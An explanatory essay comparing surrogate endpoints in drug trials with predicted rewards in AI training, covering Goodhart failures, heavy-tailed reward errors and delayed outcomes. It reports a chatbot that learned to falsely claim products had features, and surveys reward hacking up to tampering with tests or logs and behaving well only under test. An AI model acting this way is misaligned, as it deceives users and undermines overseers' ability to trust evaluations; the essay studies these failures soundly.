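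Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects a predictor, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as predictors. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the highest true reward that each predictor could reach. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in two of the tests with noisy labels. The results therefore show that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but they don't establish the exact formula. Like the trivia experiment, these tests reweighted stored replies instead of training a policy, and they used no human ratings.

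### Why rare, huge errors are worse

In the first invented example, bad outputs took over only because the model was free to move as far as a KL divergence of 6.4. A limit of 0.1 would have kept their share below 4 percent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that even a very strict limit can fail if the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows.

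Suppose the chance of an output scoring above t is 1/t², a heavy tail. Outputs scoring above 1,000 are then one in a million. If training makes them 1 percent of all outputs, the average score rises by at least about 10, while the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.08. Training toward even rarer, higher-scoring outputs can produce the same rise with a smaller divergence. With a light tail, such as a chance of e^(−t), the divergence needed for a given rise does not shrink toward zero as the outputs get rarer.

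| Outputs that training favours | New share of outputs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Scores above 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| Scores above 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

If the predictor's huge scores are errors, the predicted reward can grow without limit while more than 99 percent of the outputs barely change, so their average true quality barely changes either. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them.

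Light-tailed errors are safer if they are also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, if quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty can raise true quality as far as the developer likes. But errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice, and without independence, light tails don't guarantee that true quality will rise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. More optimization then lowers true quality, and lowers it faster when the errors have a lighter tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls such a decline the strong form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

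The limited evidence on actual reward models is reassuring about heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models. The first model's scores looked light-tailed on text written by a language model, but the results on random strings were ambiguous. The second model's scores also looked light-tailed, but it was tested only on random strings. They then searched for strings that the first model would score unusually high. The best string scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02. Other reward models may behave differently, particularly if they predict heavy-tailed quantities, such as how much a customer will spend.

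The choice of method also matters. Best-of-n sampling picks only from replies that the original model has just produced, and these will hardly ever include a one-in-a-billion output. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe failure for a family of rewards with moderately heavy tails, which does not include tails as heavy as 1/t².

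A forecast of whether a customer will renew lies between 0 and 1, so its error cannot exceed 1. This rules out the failure that no KL limit can prevent. The ordinary failure can still happen, as it did in the first invented example, where the error was never larger than 2. According to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), when scores have a fixed maximum, what matters is how many outputs score close to it.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

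In all of these experiments, the correct score existed at the time of training but took a lot of resources to obtain, so the experiments tested imperfect judges rather than delayed outcomes. A delay adds another problem if the model can influence the expectations of the person giving the score.

Many developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how it will turn out, so the rating is a kind of predicted reward. A chatbot can raise the rating by giving better advice or by making the person more optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings with ratings given after the person learns what happened. They simulated the consequences, a method they call hindsight simulation, because waiting for real ones would be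 slow and exposing people to bad ones could be unethical.

Their main test simulated a shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot which of three products has it. The true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product without the feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Another language model played the customers and supplied the ratings.

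When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it trained on ratings given after the simulated customer found out whether the product was suitable, both measures rose. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
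|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The differences in the other rows are too large to be due to chance, but they come from ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies from a small model. Customers also had no other way to check a claim, which made deception unusually easy.

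Hindsight works here because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so false promises no longer help. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. Their argument covers deception, but not every way of exploiting a flawed simulation. If the simulator wrongly predicted that people would be happy with a certain brand, a chatbot could get high ratings by honestly recommending it. In the shop, the simulator only had to report whether a product had a feature. Predicting whether the buyer would still be happy with the product a year later would be much harder.

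Participants in this study learned within the same session whether an imaginary purchase met an assigned requirement, so the outcomes were not truly delayed. The study compares judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, which is only one part of the problem of delay.

### Tests with later outcomes

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the model more but could not compute future use during training, so it trained the model mainly with a reward model that predicted which of two replies human annotators would find more engaging. To choose training examples, Meta used other models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up.

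Meta then gave each new version to randomly chosen users for a week and compared their use with that of people on the current version. It measured breadth, the share of the test period in which people used the product, and depth, the amount of use among those who used it. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch did better than the one before. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

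Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. Yet breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The new version also used far more emojis. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored version 12 higher in only 43.7 percent of comparisons, and this disagreement was a warning sign before release. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60 percent and treats anything above 65 percent as suspicious. The next three versions stayed below that limit, and use rose again.

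Nie and colleagues attribute the setback to overoptimization, which is plausible, but the versions differed in several ways, and a threshold based on one failure is little more than a rule of thumb. In their data, predictors also seem to go out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5 percent of that month's comparisons, but on only 57.2 percent of the next batch, less than four weeks later. In a separate randomized test, training on recent conversations instead of older ones increased depth by 10.6 percent.

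Meta's tests measured a real outcome, but only days after training. That outcome was also another surrogate, because someone who spends more time talking to an artificial character is not necessarily better off. The tests did not measure whether users were better off.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a language model that proposes treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A separate model, fitted to hospital records, estimates how each proposal would affect the patient's final outcome and chooses among them. That outcome is truly delayed, but the language model never trains on it and learns instead from what clinicians did. The evidence also comes from old records, and no patient received the treatments that the system chose. CAST is a reminder that such records can be a very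 poor guide to a new way of treating people.

Simulators can also be used to study delay, because a computer can simulate months in minutes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, the benchmark in which a daily restocking score misled an agent about 90-day profit, also tested whether leading models respond to slow damage. In some of its simulated businesses, customers who received incomplete deliveries gradually ordered less. Nine models ran 323 such quarters. In 21 percent of them, the model connected the falling orders to its own incomplete deliveries. In 4 percent, it made that connection and then protected all its customers within three days.

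The researchers then trained an open model by having it continue from mornings saved in earlier runs. On a business it had not seen, the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25 to 8 percent, but the gain in average profit was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The model faced the delayed effects of its decisions, although only in a simulation. A simulator is also a predictor, and a policy that does well in it may be relying on the simulator's mistakes.

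None of these experiments trained a language model on a forecast of an outcome months away and then waited for the outcome. If such an experiment exists, it has attracted little notice. A long wait would also slow remedies such as envelope sampling, which identifies the outputs that most need a true label. An expert can label a clinical note the same day, but each round of labels for sales conversations would take a year.

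## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI training hold, and where does it break?

Without a direct test of training on long-term forecasts, the case for expecting trouble rests partly on an analogy with drugs. That analogy holds only as far as the causes of failure are the same in both. Both drugs and chatbots can cause harm that the measurement misses. Other causes of failure depend on how many candidates someone searches or whether the thing being tested can react to the test, and drugs and AI systems differ greatly in those respects.

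### The argument in premises

1. Some drugs improved a surrogate endpoint that predicted patients' outcomes well, and still did patients no good or harmed them.
2. They failed because a new treatment can change how the surrogate relates to the outcome, which can also happen outside medicine.
3. A predicted reward stands in for a delayed outcome as a surrogate endpoint stands in for a clinical endpoint.
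4. Training favours behaviours that raise the predicted reward, as drug developers favour compounds that improve the surrogate.
5. Therefore an AI system trained on a predicted reward can raise its score while leaving the delayed outcome no better or worse, even if the predictor was accurate on past cases.

Randomized trials have established premise 1, but they do not show that harm is common. Naci and colleagues estimated that cancer drugs approved early had shortened lives in 4 of 90 uses.

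Premise 2 is sound but limited. The mathematical examples of the surrogate paradox contain only probabilities, so they would work equally well if the treatment were a sales message. But specific drug mechanisms, such as blocking sodium channels, don't carry over to a sales agent, so anyone who applies the argument to one has to name a plausible off-target effect. For example, a message might rush customers into an annual plan and leave them resentful months after the forecast was made.

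Premise 3 holds less well, and the difference makes predicted rewards look worse. A biomarker measures the patient's body after the drug has acted on it. With many reward models, the policy writes the text that the predictor scores. The medical equivalent would be a drug that changed the laboratory's reading without changing the blood. A forecast based on what customers do, such as booking a set-up session, is closer to a biomarker.

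Premise 4 is true but leaves out a safeguard. Drug developers also screen compounds for toxicity before a large trial, while a training run may have no filter except the score and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

We can conclude only that such a failure is possible. The figure of 4 in 90 is not an estimate of how often it happens in AI training, where the number of candidates, the quality of the predictors and the outcomes all differ.

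The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if it ranks even one policy above a better one. Nearly every surrogate endpoint would be hackable in this sense. Haemoglobin A1c, for instance, would rank ACCORD's intensive regimen above empagliflozin. A definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, reproduced in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is stricter. It requires that the reward correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and that the policy that fully optimizes it do worse than the reference policy on the true reward. With placebo as the reference, torcetrapib would meet this definition because it was harmful, but dalcetrapib would not because it was only ineffective.

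### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and they call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, anyone who picks the option with the highest measure also picks a large error. In the earlier example of a company comparing 10,000 policies, the winner's true gain was half its score, but it was still a gain, as is usual with this kind of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If large errors are common enough relative to large values of the goal, a higher measure goes with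 a lower goal among the top scores.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The predictor may have been too simple, or the world may work differently in that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

In causal failure, an intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the outcome. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without any pupil learning more.

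Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras for the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant discuss no medical cases, but most of the drug failures fit their causal category.

| Case | Likely kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs whose effect on a surrogate shrank in later trials | Regressional | Regulators had picked them partly for lucky early results |
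| Epoetin with a high haematocrit target | Extremal, causal or both | Thicker blood may be dangerous, and so may the drug |
| Fluoride | Causal | It changed the bone that the scan was measuring |
| Dalcetrapib | Causal | Raising HDL did nothing useful by itself |
| Interleukin-2 in HIV | Causal | It raised CD4 counts without suppressing the virus |
| Encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib | Causal, with added harm | The drugs also damaged patients directly |

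Random error cannot explain the deaths in CAST. Ordinary error makes a chosen drug less beneficial than it looked, and researchers had so few drugs to choose from that they were unlikely to pick one because of an extreme error.

It is uncertain whether the failures classed as extremal came from pushing the surrogate too far. The epoetin trials could not separate the effect of a high haematocrit from that of the drug. Smaller doses of fluoride also failed to prevent spinal fractures, which counts against the idea that doctors had simply pushed bone density too far. The extra deaths in ACCORD probably did not come from lowering blood sugar too far, because patients in ADVANCE reached nearly the same level without an increase in deaths.

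In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, a doctor who uses a heart recording to pick out low-risk patients is selecting. Giving a drug to remove the abnormal beats intervenes on the measure without repairing the damaged heart muscle.

This explains why a benefit fails to appear, but not why more patients die. In two of the three causal diagrams in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, the intervention need not affect the goal at all. In the third, it changes a shared cause of the measure and the goal. Flecainide is closer to this third case, since it probably affected both premature beats and survival by blocking sodium channels. But Manheim and Garrabrant use the diagram to explain why a measure becomes less informative, not why the goal gets worse. Their general description, a collapse of the statistical relationship between measure and goal, does not quite fit either. With the invented heart drug,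 beats and risk remained perfectly correlated among treated patients, yet every forecast for them was 7.1 points too low.

None of the medical failures involved deception by the drug itself, because a molecule has no intentions. Drug companies do respond to what regulators reward, and they may choose endpoints that suit them. But torcetrapib's failure can be explained without this, since its own developer ran the trial that ended the drug's development.

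AI training can involve all four kinds. Gao and colleagues describe a causal case in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length. Selecting answers by their score then makes them longer but no better. In their experiments, such an error would look much like noise, because the answers had no further effects. By contrast, each message from an AI sales agent changes what a customer knows and feels, so training the agent combines a large search with a new intervention.

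*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that developers can understand and address regressional and extremal failures beforehand, while causality is an additional challenge. One safeguard is to keep a policy close to the original model, which limits how far a search can go into unfamiliar outputs but does much less about a harm already present in familiar ones. The CAST pilot compared only four drugs with placebo, and searching less hard among them would not have revealed that flecainide was dangerous. Staying close to the original model would help if the predictor had learned from the outcomes of that model's own behaviour, but in the sales example it learned from human salespeople.

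### What carries over

A surrogate that worked for past interventions may fail for a new one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) presents a method for dealing with this problem when companies score changes to a language-model product with an automated test, or eval. The method is meant to identify which changes a company can release without an A/B test, a randomized comparison on real users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses trial-level association from medicine, treating each past change to the product as one trial.

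He also proves that this is a separate question from the Prentice criterion. The criterion can hold within every past change even if the eval is useless for predicting which changes help users, and it can fail within every change even if the eval predicts their effects exactly.

His running example is a customer support agent. The eval measures whether its replies solve the customer's problem, and the outcome is whether the customer needs no human help and does not come back within seven days. With invented but realistic numbers, the true R² between effects on the eval and effects on the outcome is 0.6, but measurement noise would make it appear to be 0.24. If the company accepts a 10 percent risk that a released change does no good, it can release 14 percent of changes on the eval alone and discard 6 percent. The other 80 percent still need an A/B test.

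Schultzberg says his strongest assumption is that the new change comes from the same population as the old ones. Drug regulators face the same difficulty when a drug works in a new way. Pooling different kinds of change can hide the problem. In one of his constructed examples, the eval has no predictive value within either of two kinds of change, yet the pooled R² is 0.81. This can happen when one kind both scores higher and works better on average. Pooling unrelated classes of drug could mislead a regulator in the same way.

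He tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. The R² was only 0.023. A headline could be released without a test only if its rating improved by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline had to be tested. Because clarity and clicks are different aims, this example shows the method rejecting a bad surrogate but is no evidence about how good typical evals are.

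In both fields, people also miss effects they don't measure. Adding measurements helps with the effects somebody has thought of. Torcetrapib's investigators recorded blood pressure and blood salts, but these could not account for the deaths. A company could track complaints and refunds alongside the renewal forecast and still miss customers who quietly decide to leave.

Confidence in a surrogate can delay the test that would show it is unreliable. Many cardiologists thought it unethical to withhold antiarrhythmics, and patients are reluctant to join a confirmatory trial once they can get the drug anyway. Schultzberg describes a statistical version of this problem. Once a company releases high-scoring changes without testing them, it observes real outcomes only for changes with middling scores. If high scores stop leading to better results, the data from the remaining tests can look the same.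 He proposes A/B testing a random share of the high-scoring changes anyway. Companies can do this more easily than drug makers, because they can assign users to versions without recruiting them into a trial.

### Larger searches and models that can recognize a scorer

AI training involves far more candidates than drug development. Suppose the sales agent trains for 200 rounds with 10,000 conversations each. If one conversation in 100,000 uses a tactic that the forecast wrongly rewards, that tactic will appear about 20 times during training, even if it never becomes more common. A company comparing five drugs has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including a molecule that rare.

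Errors also accumulate differently in drugs and AI training. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone was an accidental side effect that did nothing to raise HDL, whereas training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior the predictor wrongly scores highly. Some drugs are closer to the AI case. Sodium channel blockers seem to have suppressed premature heartbeats and endangered the heart through the same action, so doctors who preferred the drugs that suppressed beats best may have been choosing the more dangerous ones.

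*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes of agents that satisfied an objective as written but not as intended. It concludes that developers should distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. The anecdotes show how varied the loopholes are, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

A capable model may also represent how its developers score it, which no drug can do. When Gao and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022, they judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might break down once models could. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the later evidence and sorts it into four levels. At the first level, a model exaggerates surface features such as length or flattery. At the second, it fabricates reasoning for an answer it reached another way. At the third,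 it exploits a judge's known biases, and at the fourth, it tampers with the tests or logs.

Wang and colleagues cite evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. They present their overall explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, drug trials are a poor guide to the most serious failures of AI training, because a drug's harms do not depend on whether it is being tested. Flecainide, for example, acted on the heart the same way inside CAST and outside it. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test, so even a randomized trial that measured the right outcome could give false reassurance.

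### Faster correction

AI developers also have advantages that drug companies lack. They can run a reward model on millions of outputs and inspect the ones with suspiciously high scores. If they find a mistake, they can correct the reward model, whereas doctors who find that HDL is misleading can only look for another biomarker. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that developers usually collect new human comparisons of the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds. Each round requires more labour and another training run, so they looked for a better way to choose which outputs to label.

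Checking each new policy can be cheap when true judgements are available. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small sample of expensive judgements to correct a cheap automated score, then tests whether the correction still holds for each policy. On 4,961 prompts and five policies, with expensive judgements for 5 percent of the data, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly 99 percent of the time at one fourteenth of the cost. The test also flagged the one adversarial policy. In medicine, the equivalent would be a small confirmatory trial for every new drug, finished before anyone relied on the surrogate.

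A delayed outcome removes much of this advantage. The sales company can query its forecast a million times in a day without learning anything about renewals, and each correction based on real renewals takes a year.

The size of an AI agent's first release matters more than how quickly the company can withdraw it, because the harm may not show until customers are due to renew. Suppose the agent deals with 1,000 new customers a week and puts many of them off renewing. When the first renewals come due a year later, 52,000 customers have already dealt with it, and switching it off immediately doesn't help them. If the company limits the agent to 50 customers a week for the first year, only 2,600 are affected. Once their renewals are in, that is enough to detect a fall in the renewal rate from 70 to 65 percent against an equally large comparison group.

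### Is "proxy" the right description?

Calling both biomarkers and predicted rewards "proxies" may suggest a closer resemblance than there is. The talk abstract *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* objects that researchers often ask only whether a surrogate and its target are correlated, when they should ask whether each further improvement in the surrogate still brings a matching improvement in the target. It compares this with the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's supply to match demand. The objection is correct, and the drug failures support it. Premature heartbeats and HDL were both correlated with patients' outcomes, but improving them did not bring a matching improvement in those outcomes. However, the objection is to how researchers judge proxies, so they can accept it and still use the word "proxy".

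Another worry is that the word "proxy" covers different things. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximizing a proxy does harm, and distinguishes two types. A subset proxy counts only some of the things that matter. A correlated proxy, such as premature heartbeats without symptoms, measures something that may not matter at all but tends to accompany what does.

Neth's main model concerns trade-offs. Suppose only happiness x and beauty y matter, their total value is x + y, and limited resources require that:

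2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best achievable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone leaves x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4. Neth builds on a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, under which full optimization drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. Whether this leaves people worse off than before depends on how much they had of the omitted things and how much they valued them.

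The theorem extends to correlated proxies, but the trade-off it describes does not explain the drug failures. Flecainide did not steady the heartbeat by taking resources away from survival. The trade-off fits the sales agent better, because a conversation has limited time, and pressing for a set-up session leaves less of it for explaining what the software cannot do. A proxy can therefore fail for different reasons in medicine and in AI training.

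*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* makes the best case that proxy failures in government, evolution and AI share one core mechanism despite their physical differences. When a system pursues a goal by optimizing an imperfect proxy, the paper argues, pressure arises that pushes the proxy away from the goal. This account justifies a shared warning and describes AI training well, but it describes CAST poorly, because researchers chose among a few existing molecules and no continuing pressure weakened the link between premature beats and survival. "Proxy" is a reasonable name for what the cases share, but anyone choosing a remedy still has to find out which mechanism is causing the failure.

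One remedy Neth discusses is to optimize a proxy until things get worse, then stop and build a better one. Neth concedes that this is hard when the effects are delayed. When the reward is based on a predicted outcome, the effects are delayed by definition, so the signal to stop arrives after training has ended.

### Borrowing the warning without the test

Other AI researchers have taken less from medicine than Schultzberg did. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, borrows the principle that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest, but most of the paper is about sample size. If a harm occurs once in 100 prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of missing it. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the test would need about 300,000 prompts to keep the chance that low.

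In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study process scores, which rate the steps an AI agent took as well as its final result. They cite Prentice and the 1996 paper by Fleming and DeMets, and call process scores surrogates "in exactly this sense". Without seeing the fix, their agents had to write a software test that fails because of a known bug and would pass once someone fixed it. In 1,255 attempts they produced 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, which is all a developer could have checked at that stage. Failing on the faulty code was a weak surrogate for being a useful test, since only 208 of the 722 then passed with the real fix, did so again on a repeat run, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code.

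Yan and colleagues then tested whether a language model that read the agent's steps could improve the prediction. They measured how often a prediction ranked a good test above a bad one, where guessing would score 0.5. A prediction based on the visible result and the cost of the attempt scored 0.826. Adding scores from a judge model with 32 billion parameters raised this by 0.050 (0.013 to 0.095), while four smaller judges produced no detectable improvement. Most of the large judge's contribution disappeared once the prediction included simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read.

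Yan and colleagues use a test from psychology that is nearly the reverse of the Prentice criterion. Prentice asked whether the treatment adds anything to the forecast once the surrogate is known, while Yan and colleagues ask whether the score adds anything once the visible result and the cost are known. A score could pass their test and still be dangerous to train on. They didn't train an agent on the scores, so their results show how well the scores describe existing behaviour, but not what would happen if an agent were optimized to raise them.

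### Goals

A drug has no goals, so drug trials provide no evidence about which goals a trained AI system acquires. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes this problem, goal misgeneralization, in which a deployed agent pursues goals at odds with those its training objective encoded, from reward hacking, in which an agent does well by the proxy reward and badly by the true one.

The second problem can arise even if the reward is right. Suppose the sales agent was trained on a perfect forecast of renewals, and the customers who renewed during training were also the ones who talked longest. The agent might learn to pursue long conversations, and keep doing so with new customers who find them irritating. A better surrogate would not prevent this, and the torcetrapib and statin cases don't show how likely it is.
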